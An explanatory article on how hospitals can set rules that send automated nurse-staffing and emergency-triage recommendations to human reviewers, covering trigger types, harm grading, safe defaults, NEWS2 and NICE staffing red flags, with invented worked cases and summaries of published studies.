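# Rule-triggered human review of automated clinical staffing and triage decisions

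## What the software decides and where a person comes in

Rule-triggered human review is a safeguard on hospital software that recommends how many nurses a shift needs, who works it, or how soon a patient needs care. The hospital sets written rules in advance for when a person must review the software's output before anyone acts on it. Output that triggers none of these rules takes effect without review.

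A *recommendation* is a staffing level, roster, nurse assignment or triage level that the software proposes. A *trigger* is a written rule that sends a recommendation to a person, the *reviewer*, and its *threshold* is the number at which the rule takes effect. The reviewer can accept, change or reject the recommendation.

### Staffing software

Staffing software forecasts how many patients each ward will have, using past admissions, booked operations, the day of the week and current patients. It then estimates the *required hours*, the nursing time those patients need in a shift, based on their *acuity*, meaning how ill they are and how much nursing care they need. It uses the required hours to build a roster, assigning named nurses to shifts within the rules on rest, contracts and qualifications. At the start of the shift, it may also propose which nurse takes which patients. Some products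 do one of these jobs and some do all four. HCA, a large American hospital company, has a system called Timpani for this kind of work.

An error in an early step carries into later ones. If the forecast misses six admissions, the required hours will be too low, and a roster that matches them exactly will still leave the ward short of staff.

### Triage software and the five-level scale

Triage means sorting patients by clinical severity, so that the sickest are seen first and scarce staff go where they are needed most. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (Souza, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition. Triage software proposes an urgency level from what staff know in the first few minutes: age, complaint, vital signs, past records and often the nurse's typed note. In an emergency department, the triage nurse works with the software. On a telephone line,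 it helps a nurse or call handler choose between an ambulance, a same-day appointment and advice. In an app, the patient answers the questions alone.

The common triage scales have five levels. On the Emergency Severity Index, widely used in the United States, level 1 is the most urgent. An invented patient, a man of 71, has had a cough and fever for three days. His pulse is 104, he breathes 22 times a minute, and he is awake and talking. The nurse asks whether he needs a life-saving intervention now, such as a breathing tube, which would put him at level 1. He doesn't. She then asks whether he is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, which would mean level 2. It appears he is not. The remaining levels depend on how many kinds of resource the visit will probably take: two or more is level 3, one is level 4, and none is level 5. He will need blood tests and a chest X-ray,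 and perhaps antibiotics through a drip, which puts him at level 3. But his pulse and breathing rate are each a reason to consider level 2, because they are above the adult thresholds of 100 and 20.

*Undertriage* means assigning a less urgent level than the condition needs. If he needs level 2 and gets level 3, he sits in the waiting room while an infection gets worse. *Overtriage* is the opposite error, such as assigning him level 1, where he would occupy a resuscitation team that somebody else may need.

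Reducing undertriage (missed critical illness) usually means accepting more overtriage (needless escalation), and vice versa. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) projected that software-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but add 45 to 120 needless escalations. They based these figures on assumed illness rates and cut-offs, and no hospital has observed them. Nurses also make both errors without software. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026), an ethnographic study of three Danish departments, lists both among the known problems of triage scales, along with differences due to staff experience.

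### How much triage software is in real use

Published research describes a few triage systems at work in live departments and many more that exist only as models tested on old records. Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found six studies that met their criteria. Two involved software running in real time: a Korean voice system that writes up the triage interview, and a Chinese model for spotting critically ill patients, with a mis-triage rate of 0.9% against 1.2% for the traditional system. The other four were prototypes, early models or research evaluations. One of them tested a symptom app on 378 patients in Germany and found that it undertriaged 8.9%. (The review's abstract presents that 8.9% as a reduction in errors, which it is not.)

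*Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) covers eight studies, most of them retrospective and with little nurse involvement. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) covers all AI decision support in emergency departments. Of the 20 studies with an evaluation, eight tested the system live or prospectively and seven used only retrospective data. None of the 23 studies in the review used a generative language model, though the search stopped in February 2025. Souza and colleagues, who searched until September 2025, found two studies of ChatGPT among their 19, and still judged many current tools too unreliable for safe large-scale use.

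The models rank patients well. In all four adult studies that Ashour and colleagues pooled, the software was better than conventional triage at ranking patients who later needed critical care or deteriorated above those who did not. But someone still has to choose the cut-off above which a patient is classed as urgent, and few studies reported how the software performed at a specific cut-off. The only randomised trial among the review's 27 studies tested remote triage, not a predictive model.

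These counts overlap because several reviews include the same studies. The reviews also count only papers, and many hospitals can use a commercial product that no paper has studied. They therefore support calling the evidence thin, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many departments have bought the software. They are even less useful for staffing software, since Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded scheduling studies.

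### Three ways to place a person

A hospital that installs such software can have a person review every recommendation, let them all take effect without review, or have a person review only those that a rule selects. The table compares these options for 1,000 triage recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. All figures are illustrative. Each review takes three minutes, and reviewers correct four in five of the wrong recommendations they see. The rule selects 150 recommendations, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones.

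| Arrangement | Reviews | Staff time | Errors corrected | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | 50 hours | 40 | 10 |
| Nobody reviews | 0 | none | 0 | 50 |
| A person reviews what a rule selects | 150 | 7.5 hours | 28 | 22 |

The rule sends 15% of all recommendations to a reviewer (its *trigger rate*). It catches 70% of the wrong recommendations (its *sensitivity*), and 23% of the recommendations it sends to a reviewer are wrong (its *positive predictive value*).

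On these numbers, reviewing everything is the safest choice, but it takes nearly seven times the hours. It also assumes that reviewers stay equally alert however much they review. Someone who checks a thousand recommendations and finds 950 of them correct may well start approving them without proper scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. If the reviewer of everything corrects only half the errors, 25 take effect, compared with 22 under the rule. Reviewing everything lets fewer errors through than the rule only if the reviewer corrects more than 56% of them.

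The rule fails to send fifteen of the wrong recommendations to a person, so even a careful reviewer cannot catch them. Effective review therefore depends on the rule selecting the right cases.

### An older model: the National Early Warning Score

Hospitals used rules to send cases to people long before they used machine learning. Early warning scores, also called track-and-trigger systems, turn a patient's vital signs into a number that determines who comes to the bedside. Before the Royal College of Physicians launched a common score in 2012, many British hospitals used different ones, so a nurse who changed hospitals might have to learn a new system. The College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version, NEWS2.

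A nurse takes six measurements. Each is given 0 to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. Here are the scores for the man with the cough, using the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017).

| Measurement | His value | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
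| Air or extra oxygen | air | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 104 | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

None of these values is alarming alone. Together they call for an urgent assessment, under the scheme in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017):

| Score | Who responds | Minimum monitoring |
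|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody extra; routine scoring goes on | Every 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A registered nurse, who decides whether to escalate | Every 4–6 hours |
| 3 in one measurement | The patient's medical team | Hourly |
| 5–6 | A clinician or team competent in acute illness, urgently | Hourly |
| 7 or more | A team with critical care skills, as an emergency | Continuous |

Adding up the points matters because a patient can reach a total of 12 without any single extreme value, and a rule triggered only by extreme values would miss him. The first version of the score treated a single extreme value as equivalent to a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians dropped this after an analysis of a large patient dataset. Escalating on single extreme values added 40% to the workload, compared with escalating at a total of 5 or more, and detected only 3% more adverse outcomes. The original working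 party had worried about alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to a trigger that fires too often because most of its alerts are false alarms.

How often the score triggers a review depends on whether one counts patients or sets of observations. The Royal College of Physicians reports a score of 5 or more for about 5% of patients in a typical acute medical admissions area, and elsewhere for about 20% of sets of observations in a typical large hospital. The gap may arise partly because patients who score 5 are observed every hour and those who score 0 may be observed only twice a day, so high-scoring patients contribute more sets of observations. The 20% figure may also be too high because the study cited for it is described elsewhere in the same document as a study of patients with sepsis. A hospital that planned its response team using the wrong rate could be off by a factor of four.

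NEWS2 has other parts that a software trigger needs. It sets a *safe default* for the time before a reviewer responds. A patient who scores 5 or 6 gets hourly monitoring until someone has reviewed them and written a plan. It excludes children under 16 and pregnant patients, and a worried clinician can escalate whatever the score. Hospitals also run NEWS2 electronically. Under NNUH's *Critical illness risk assessment tool*, a Norwich hospital trust's policy, staff record the score on the ward's electronic system, and any score of 1 or above starts the response.

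Unlike NEWS2, which prompts a review when a patient appears ill, a trigger on staffing or triage software prompts one when a recommendation looks doubtful or an error in it would be grave. The reviewer then sees the software's recommendation before forming a view.

### Two recommendations from start to finish

Both cases are invented, thresholds included.

A surgical ward has 24 patients for a twelve-hour day shift. The software estimates that 12 patients need two hours of nursing each, eight need three and a half, and the four sickest need six, for a total of 76 hours. The ward normally has six nurses, but the software recommends five because another ward is even shorter of staff. Five nurses provide 60 hours, or 79% of the total, and the hospital's rule triggers human review below 90%. The recommendation goes to the duty nurse manager, and the safe default is to keep all six nurses on the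 ward until she responds. She calls the ward and learns that two of the five nurses are temporary staff who have never worked there, which the count of hours doesn't show. She changes the recommendation to six nurses, which covers 95% of the required hours, finds someone from the hospital's reserve for the other ward, and records her reasons.

The man with the cough arrives in the emergency department that same morning. The triage nurse enters his complaint and vital signs, and ticks "alert". The software recommends level 3, but gives a 34% probability that he belongs at level 1 or 2. The department's trigger sends any recommendation of level 3 or below to a senior nurse when that probability is at least 20%. Until she reviews his case, he is treated as level 2 and waits in a monitored bay instead of the waiting room. When she talks to him, he answers politely but thinks it is Sunday, and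 his daughter says he has been muddled only since breakfast. New confusion scores 3 on NEWS2, which raises his total from 6 to 9 and requires the emergency team. The senior nurse changes his level to 2, calls the team, and enters the confusion in his record.

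## Choosing which recommendations need review

A hospital needs to know what its software can recommend before it can write sensible triggers, so the first design step is to list every recommendation, with the circumstances in which it might come up, and to grade the harm it would do if it were wrong. The circumstances matter because the same recommendation can be harmless for one patient and fatal for another. Triage level 3 suits a man with a stomach upset who needs blood tests and a drip, but a man with chest pain who is given the same level may spend an hour in the waiting room while having a heart attack.

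### Grading the harm of an error

The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, whether staff can reverse the error, and how soon the harm would occur. The six examples below and their grades are invented. In a real hospital, the nurses and doctors who do the work should set the grades.

| Recommendation | Worst plausible result if wrong | Can staff reverse it? | Time until harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
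| Move a nurse off an intensive care unit | A patient on a ventilator dies unwatched | Yes, if someone calls the nurse back in time | Minutes | High |
| Send a patient with chest pain to the waiting room | Death, or lasting damage to the heart | Only in part | Minutes to hours | High |
| Tell a caller with an asthma attack to see a doctor within two days | The caller stops breathing at home | Hardly, as nobody is watching | Hours | High |
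| Leave a surgical ward one nurse short for a day shift | Late observations and missed medicines | Yes, by finding cover during the shift | Hours | Moderate |
| Put a sprained ankle at level 3 instead of 4 | Other patients wait longer | Yes | Hours | Low |
| Roster two newly qualified nurses together on a night next month | An unsafe night | Yes, at any time before then | Weeks | Low |

An error should get a high grade if it could kill or permanently injure someone before the next routine check, when staff would normally notice it. The roster gets a low grade, even though the night itself could be dangerous, because a manager has weeks to spot the pairing. The caller with asthma gets a high grade because nobody will look at him again, whereas in a waiting room a passing nurse might see him struggling.

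Grading also requires a hospital to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, a test of a symptom tool, set separate limits in advance: 5% for undertriage of urgent cases, 15% for undertriage of non-urgent cases and 30% for overtriage. The tool exceeded both undertriage limits, at 6.9% for urgent cases and 18.4% for non-urgent ones, but its overtriage rate of 11% was well within the limit. A single accuracy figure would not have shown which kinds of error were over the limit.

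Averages can also hide errors in triaging the sickest patients. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of children's emergency triage, reports that the fine-tuned model made some kinds of dangerous undertriage errors less often than a comparison model did. However, the fine-tuned model recognised only 38.2% of the children who truly belonged at level 1.

The software's recommendations imply priorities even if nobody has stated any. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked 18 configurations of language models how likely each patient was to need emergency care, and separately asked for a recommendation. They then calculated how much weight on missed emergencies, relative to false alarms, would best explain the answers. This implied weight varied widely between models, and between settings of the same model. Stating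 the desired weight in plain words usually moved the recommendations in the intended direction, but those of some smaller models hardly changed when the models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

### Six kinds of trigger, and what each misses

A *mandatory category* is a type of case that always goes to a person, whatever the software's confidence level. England's ambulance services use such categories for category 2 calls, which are serious emergencies, including strokes and heart attacks. *FOI 231034 Training Slides* (2025), from south-east England's ambulance service (SECAmb), explains that a national group sorted these calls by their route through the triage software, NHS Pathways. Some symptom codes mean immediate dispatch, and others allow a clinician to review the call. Strokes and heart attacks always get an immediate response, while about 40% of category 2 callers could get a call-back,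 according to ITV News' *Some patients calling 999 to be redirected to GP or treatment centre* (2023). The list therefore also protects some patients from a review that would delay their help.

The 111 telephone line, for less urgent problems, has a similar rule. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025 26* set a target that at least 95% of calls initially assessed as needing a category 3 or 4 ambulance should get remote clinical intervention. Review by category is clearly practical on a national scale. But the category 2 scheme mainly looks for callers who don't need an ambulance, so we can learn little from its results about how well such a rule finds missed emergencies.

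A mandatory review category misses whatever its writers left out, and they may think only of well-known emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. None of the tool's 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta undertriaged the case. In the main test, 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%) did, including 28 about an asthma attack and five about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A list of textbook emergencies would therefore have sent reviewers the cases that the tool already handled well. The 64 responses cover only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, so 52% is not a general error rate.

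The test also suggests that a fixed rule should define each mandatory category. ChatGPT Health can display a suicide helpline banner. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. A rule requiring human review for every patient with recorded suicidal thoughts would apply to both versions.

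A trigger on the *measured state of the ward* compares a recommendation with current conditions, such as nurse hours, free beds or queue length. The surgical ward's 90% rule is one example. Such a trigger catches recommendations that would be harmless on a quieter day. It misses anything that nobody measures, such as the two temporary nurses' lack of experience on that ward. It also fails when its figures are out of date. If staff scored acuity at six in the morning and three patients came back from theatre at noon, the trigger is using the wrong figure for required hours.

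A *low-confidence* trigger sends a recommendation to human review when the software's reported probability of being right falls below a threshold. This takes little extra work, because the software can report the probability with the recommendation. The trigger can pick out borderline cases, but it misses every error for which the reported probability is high.

*Disagreement* between software and clinician can trigger review only if the clinician records a separate judgement. This trigger misses errors that both make. The software used the nurse's "alert" tick for the man with the cough, so the two could easily have agreed on level 3. A reassuring relative could also mislead both. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline responses when a friend or relative in the written case played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise.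 About half of all these shifts were towards less urgent care.

An *out-of-range* trigger fires when the input lies outside what the developers tested, such as a child assessed by software for adults, an impossible pulse, or a missing oxygen reading. A list of permitted ranges and required fields can catch these. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) proposes a statistical version for brain scans, using a method called conformal prediction. The software returns every label that it cannot exclude at a chosen error rate. If it returns one label, the result goes through automatically. The scan goes to a specialist if there are several labels, which means that it is ambiguous, or none, which suggests that it is unlike the reference data. An unfamiliar case can still produce exactly one label, and then no trigger fires. *CRS-Triage* (2026),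 which proposes a triage model that defers uncertain cases, warns that even accurate models may be overconfident when data are incomplete or have changed.

The last kind of trigger is a *concern raised by staff, patients or relatives*. It can bring in facts that nobody has entered in the system, such as a daughter's remark that her father has been confused since breakfast. It fails when patients are alone, don't speak the language or dislike making a fuss, and when staff have learned that nobody acts on their concerns.

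### Combining harm and confidence

Harm and confidence together determine how much human attention a recommendation gets.

| Harm if wrong | Confidence at or above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Act | Act and sample later |
| Moderate | Act and sample later | Review soon |
| High | Review before any effect | Review before any effect |

"Act and sample later" means a person checks a random share of these recommendations afterwards, perhaps one in twenty. "Review soon" means the recommendation takes effect, but a reviewer looks at it within a fixed time, early enough to reverse it. Confidence makes no difference in the bottom row, which contains the mandatory categories.

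The other triggers can move a recommendation within the table. The state of the ward changes the harm grade. For example, being one nurse short may be a moderate risk at 95% of required hours and a high one at 79%. Disagreement or out-of-range input puts a recommendation in the low-confidence column, because either is a reason to distrust the software's number. The hospital should review every concern a person raises, because people soon stop raising them if it reviews only a sample.

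In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar combination for radiotherapy, where software outlines tumours and organs. A physician would review all outlines of high-risk anatomy and any others with low confidence. The paper is a narrative review, and they did not test the suggestion.

The bottom row has to stay short because almost any triage recommendation could be fatal in some imaginable case, and a hospital that grades recommendations by their worst imaginable outcome will end up reviewing everything. Some evidence supports keeping it short. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to the software. Most undertriage probably does no lasting harm, but studies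 of a few hundred patients can easily miss a death that happens once in several thousand cases.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

Suppose a department uses only a confidence trigger, and 50 of 1,000 triage recommendations are wrong, ten of them dangerously. The trigger sends 120 recommendations to a reviewer, including 30 of the wrong ones. Six of the dangerous errors have high confidence, so they take effect without review. The department then adds mandatory review categories for chest pain, breathlessness and suicidal thoughts. These send another 60 recommendations to a reviewer, including five of those six errors. At three minutes each, the extra reviews take three hours.

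Language models also make confident, dangerous errors in tests. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, built simulated triage conversations from real emergency records and asked language models to assign one of the five levels, with a score for each. They counted an error as severe undertriage if a model chose level 4 or 5 for a patient the hospital had recorded at level 1 or 2. For most models with enough such errors to compare, average confidence on these errors was about as high as on correct answers, or higher. A review threshold based on those scores would miss many of the worst errors.

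Two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident on average when they made severe errors. A confidence trigger is therefore more useful with these models, but some of their severe errors could still be above the threshold. The study also treats the recorded triage level as correct, although triage nurses make mistakes.

Current models still make errors, though better ones will leave fewer for any trigger to catch. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in four of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

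### A surgical design with four mandatory conditions

One published proposal puts a confidence trigger beside fixed categories. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, describe six agents, programs built on large language models, that would follow heart and lung surgery patients from the first risk assessment to rehabilitation. An agent must refer a decision to a clinician under any of four conditions:

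- The agent's stated confidence is below 0.75.
- The agent labels the situation as new to it.
- The action is in a fixed group: a change to the surgical plan, a discharge, or a recommendation about anaesthesia.
- Two requests compete for the same resource, and their priority scores still differ by less than 0.01 after a coordinating agent has considered them.

The designers instruct each agent to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which ordinary code then reads. If the number is missing, the code sets confidence to 0 and forces a review, a precaution any hospital could copy.

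Nobody has yet tested this design on patients. The paper works through five scenarios using the specification and estimated timings, without running the software. It claims that the design reduces alert fatigue but gives no measurements, and the specification is inconsistent on this point. One passage allows an agent to log a routine observation without human confirmation, while another requires a clinician's signature for every such entry. With a reading every five to ten minutes, the second rule would require six to twelve signatures an hour for each patient.

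The confidence condition is a weak basis for triggering review. The model generates its confidence score in much the same way as its recommendation, so a single error about the patient can produce both a wrong answer and a high score. A recommendation scored at 0.75 is not guaranteed to be right three times in four. Yamin and colleagues found a similar problem in triage. The models ranked patients well by urgency, but most of their stated probabilities did not match how often patients needed emergency care. The "new situation" condition has the same weakness, since it relies on the model to flag cases it may not handle well.

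Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be overconfident, especially in unfamiliar situations. They call 0.75 provisional and plan to calibrate it on data from 94 patients before any clinical use. One of their two methods would fit the agent's stated confidence to whether the patient later deteriorated. This would penalize an agent for being confident, and correct, that a patient was stable. The calibration should instead test whether the agent's judgment was correct.

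If a hospital could keep only one of the four conditions, it should keep the fixed group of actions, because that condition doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment.

### What happens until the reviewer answers

Every trigger that sends a recommendation for review before it takes effect needs a safe default in case the reviewer is busy with another patient. The simplest default is to *hold* the recommendation, so that nothing changes until the reviewer answers. This suits the intensive care nurse, who stays where she is. But leaving things unchanged can also be unsafe. If the software recommends calling in an extra nurse for tonight and a trigger holds the request, the ward may start the night short-staffed.

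Triage usually needs a different default, which is to *proceed at the more cautious level* until the review is done. In a hypothetical case, a man with chest pain arrives at 10:00 and the software recommends level 3. His case is in a mandatory review category, so the recommendation goes to the senior nurse, who is at a cardiac arrest until 10:40. If the recommendation is held, he has no triage level for forty minutes. He may be worse off than if no review had been triggered, because he would then have joined the queue at level 3. Under the cautious default, he counts as level 2 from 10:00, and staff can record his heart tracing while he waits for the nurse.

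English ambulance services have differed on whether to delay sending an ambulance while a clinician reviews the call. HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* reports that the London, South West and East Midlands services sent an ambulance as soon as one was free, even if the clinician had not finished. The West Midlands service had begun to delay some category 2 dispatches by up to 23 minutes to allow time for the review. The target response time for category 2 calls was 18 minutes, according to BBC News' *Some ambulance callers to be told go elsewhere*.

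Such a hold delays the caller only when an ambulance is free, because otherwise the caller would be waiting anyway. NHS England assured callers that nobody would lose their place in the queue during the assessment, but that doesn't prevent the delay if a free ambulance isn't allowed to leave. Officials reported 4% fewer journeys and no adverse incidents in the pilot.

The cautious default also has a drawback. If a department treats one patient in five as level 2 while they wait for a reviewer, its monitored bays fill up and patients who really are at level 2 wait longer. So the default works only if reviews are quick, which depends on how many reviewers are on duty.

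The remaining option is to *pass the recommendation to a second person* after a set time. It suits decisions where both holding and proceeding carry risks, such as moving a nurse between two short-staffed wards. The rule must state the second person's role, the time limit, and what happens if neither person answers. NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2026) has a provision of this kind in its rules for counting ambulance incidents. If no clinician rings back a category 5 caller, the least urgent kind, and an ambulance goes out, the incident counts as category 3.

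## Setting triggers for staffing recommendations

A hospital needs a way to measure whether it has enough nurses before it can set a trigger for staffing recommendations. It can count the patients per nurse, compare the hours that nurses will work with the hours that patients need, or watch for care that has already gone wrong.

| Measure | What the hospital must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
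| Patients per registered nurse | The number of patients and nurses | Ignores how ill the patients are |
| Shortfall against required hours | How much nursing each patient needs | Fails when the estimate is wrong |
| Reported failures of care | What went wrong, and when | Fires only after a patient has gone without care |

England's national guideline, SG1 (2014), uses all three. The government asked NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, to write it after an inquiry identified cuts in nurse numbers as one cause of very poor care at Stafford Hospital. It covers general adult wards and excludes intensive care, maternity and admission units. NICE wrote it for nurses and managers, but software could check most of its limits, since each is a number or an event.

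### Patients per nurse

NICE rejected a single nurse-to-patient ratio for every ward because patients' needs differ too much, but it accepted evidence that the risk of harm rises when a registered nurse cares for more than eight patients on a day shift. In its announcement of the guideline, NICE told managers of such wards to watch closely for failures of care, look at the ward's safety data and act if necessary. A ninth patient therefore triggers a review but isn't automatically a breach, and managers may decide to do nothing if patients are getting the care they need.

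The nurse count excludes the nurse in charge, which can change whether the trigger fires. For example, a hypothetical medical ward has 25 patients and four registered nurses on an eight-hour day shift, including the nurse in charge. The other three nurses have 8.3 patients each, so the trigger fires. If a programmer divided by four instead, the result would be 6.3 patients per nurse, and nobody would check the staffing recommendation.

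Eight patients per registered nurse is a known risk level. Ball and Griffiths (2021), in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, summarise the British studies behind this figure. Surgical patients had 26% higher odds of dying in hospitals with more than 12 patients per registered nurse than in hospitals with 8.4 or fewer. Medical patients had 11% lower odds of dying where nurses averaged six patients or fewer. Hospitals differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't prove that staffing caused the deaths. But they give no reason to assume that a ward with seven patients per nurse is safe.

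California sets legal limits instead. Under section 70217 of Title 22 of the California Code of Regulations, a nurse may have at most five patients on a medical or surgical ward, four in an emergency department and two in intensive care. Hospitals must add nurses when patients need more care than these numbers allow for. The software should apply such limits as rules that no recommendation may break, because a reviewer ordinarily has no authority to approve a sixth patient for a nurse on a medical or surgical ward. NICE's limit is suitable as a trigger because it leaves the manager a decision to make.

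A ward can meet its nurse-to-patient ratio and still have too few nurses. In *Calculating Optimal Patient to Nursing Capacity*, Ware, Blumke and colleagues compared two ways of calculating how many patients a unit could take at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. One used only the ratio, and the other recalculated capacity every hour from the patients' acuity, admissions and discharges, and the mix of staff on duty. On one acute unit, average capacity was 28.6 patients by the ratio and 21.6 by the hourly method. The unit actually had 23.2 patients, so it had room for about five more by the ratio but was already over capacity by the hourly method. The two methods agreed in the main intensive care unit. The study didn't look at harm to patients, so it can't show which figure was right.

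### Shortfall against required hours

The nurse in charge must respond at once to events that NICE calls "red flags", perhaps by getting more staff. One red flag is a shortfall in registered nurse time of more than 8 hours or 25% of what the shift requires, whichever comes first.

In NICE's first example, a shift requires 40 hours, and the flag fires when fewer than 32 are available. The 25% limit alone would allow a fall to 30, so the 8-hour limit is reached first. In the second, a shift requires 15 hours and 25% is 3.75 hours, so the flag fires below 11.25, which NICE rounds to 11 hours or less. The table adds the point where the two limits are equal and the surgical ward from the earlier example, assuming that all its nurses are registered.

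| Required hours | 8-hour limit | 25% limit | Flag fires below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 32 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 40 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| 76 | 68 | 57 | 68 |

Above 32 required hours, the flag gets stricter in percentage terms as the ward's needs grow, since eight hours is 20% of 40 but about 10.5% of 76. The surgical ward's five nurses provided 60 of the 76 hours required, a shortfall of 16, so NICE's flag would have fired along with the hospital's own 90% rule.

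Whether the flag fires also depends on shift length. Suppose a ward needs five nurses and one is off sick. On an eight-hour shift, the ward needs 40 nursing hours and has 32, a shortfall of exactly 8, so the flag does not fire. On a twelve-hour shift, it needs 60 and has 48, a shortfall of 12, so the flag fires, although the ward is missing one nurse in five either way. A hospital that changes its shift pattern should therefore recheck this threshold.

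There is some evidence for the 8-hour figure. Ball and Griffiths describe an American study of 176,696 eight-hour shifts in one hospital, in which the risk of death rose after patients had been through shifts at least eight nursing hours short. Because the study followed staffing shift by shift, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospital averages. A later study in one English hospital trust found that the hazard of death rose by 3% for each day a patient spent with registered nurse staffing below the ward's average. The researchers found no point at which the benefit of more nursing hours levelled off. So wherever a hospital sets the threshold, some shifts just inside it will carry almost as much risk as those just outside.

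### How the Safer Nursing Care Tool estimates required hours

Most acute hospitals in England estimate nursing need with the Safer Nursing Care Tool. A nurse puts each patient into one of five levels:

- Level 0: stable, with ordinary ward needs.
- Level 1a: acutely ill, or more likely to deteriorate.
- Level 1b: stable but heavily dependent on nurses.
- Level 2: unstable and in need of specialised care.
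- Level 3: in need of support for several organs.

Each level has a multiplier, the number of full-time posts a hospital needs to care for one patient at that level around the clock, with an allowance for holidays and sickness. Adding up the patients' multipliers gives the number of posts the ward needs. The average was 1.64 posts per patient in the test data for *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, by Meredith, Saville and colleagues.

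The tool was originally designed to decide how many nurses to employ, so a trigger needs a conversion from posts into hours. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes one. A ward with 20 patients, at the average of 1.64 posts per patient, needs 32.8 posts. At 37.5 hours a week, that is 1,230 paid hours. Dividing by 1.22 removes the allowance for absence and leaves about 1,008 hours a week, or 144 a day, for registered nurses and assistants together. If registered nurses provide 56% of the hours, the study's average, the ward needs about 81 registered nurse hours a day. Someone still has to divide these between the shifts before applying NICE's flag.

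Griffiths and colleagues compared the tool with nurses' own judgement on 81 units in four hospital trusts over a year. Each day, the nurse in charge scored the patients and recorded whether there had been enough staff for good care. For each hour of registered nursing per patient per day below the tool's figure, the odds that the nurse reported enough staff fell by 11%, and the odds of a report that staff had left necessary care undone rose by 14%.

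This is a fairly loose match. A shortfall of one hour per patient is large, equal to 20 nurse hours a day on a ward of 20 patients. The nurses said yes on 78% of shifts on average, and an 11% drop in the odds would lower that only to about 76%. Errors in the daily scores may have hidden a stronger link. Still, a manager who looked only at the tool's shortfall would miss many of the shifts that worried the nurse in charge.

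The study also found that nurses' reports kept improving as staffing rose above the level the tool recommends, with no sign that staffing became sufficient at that level. Surgical units had 46% lower odds of a "yes" than medical or mixed units after allowing for the shortfall, possibly because nurses there spend time taking patients to and from theatre. A hospital that uses the same threshold for all units may therefore accept too large a shortfall on surgical units.

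### Reported failures of care

Most of NICE's other red flags are failures that have already happened: a missed medicine, pain relief delayed by more than 30 minutes, vital signs not recorded on time, or a missed round of regular checks. Staff can identify these without estimating required hours. If a patient asks for pain relief at 10:00 and still has none at 10:31, there is a problem on the ward regardless of the software's calculation.

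A trigger that counts reports is reliable only if staff file them. *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* (Allen, Strange and colleagues, 2025) covers six NHS organisations in England and Wales. One matron said that nurses on a short-staffed shift put their patients before updating the records. A senior nurse wondered whether a lack of incident reports meant good care or no time to write them. The trigger may therefore fail to fire on the worst shifts.

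A hospital can avoid part of this problem by using times that staff record anyway. An electronic medicines record contains the time a dose was due and the time a nurse gave it, and the observations chart shows any gap in recording vital signs. Delays in giving pain relief on request are harder to measure because often nobody records when the patient asked. Other effects of short staffing appear in neither record. Another senior nurse told Allen and colleagues about patients who weren't washed until three in the afternoon and whose food was cold before anyone could help them eat it.

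### When the estimate itself is wrong

A study by Meredith and colleagues gives an idea of how large the errors in an automatic estimate of required hours can be. Scoring patients by hand takes a senior nurse up to 30 minutes a day on a 30-bed ward, so they built a model to predict each ward's result from data the hospital already had. These included patients' ages and diagnoses, moves between wards, and early warning scores on admission. They tested the model on 11,592 assessments from 42 wards in one English hospital. The mean error was 4.9%, and 95% of the differences from the nurses' scores were within 0.21 posts per patient, or about 13% of the average of 1.64.

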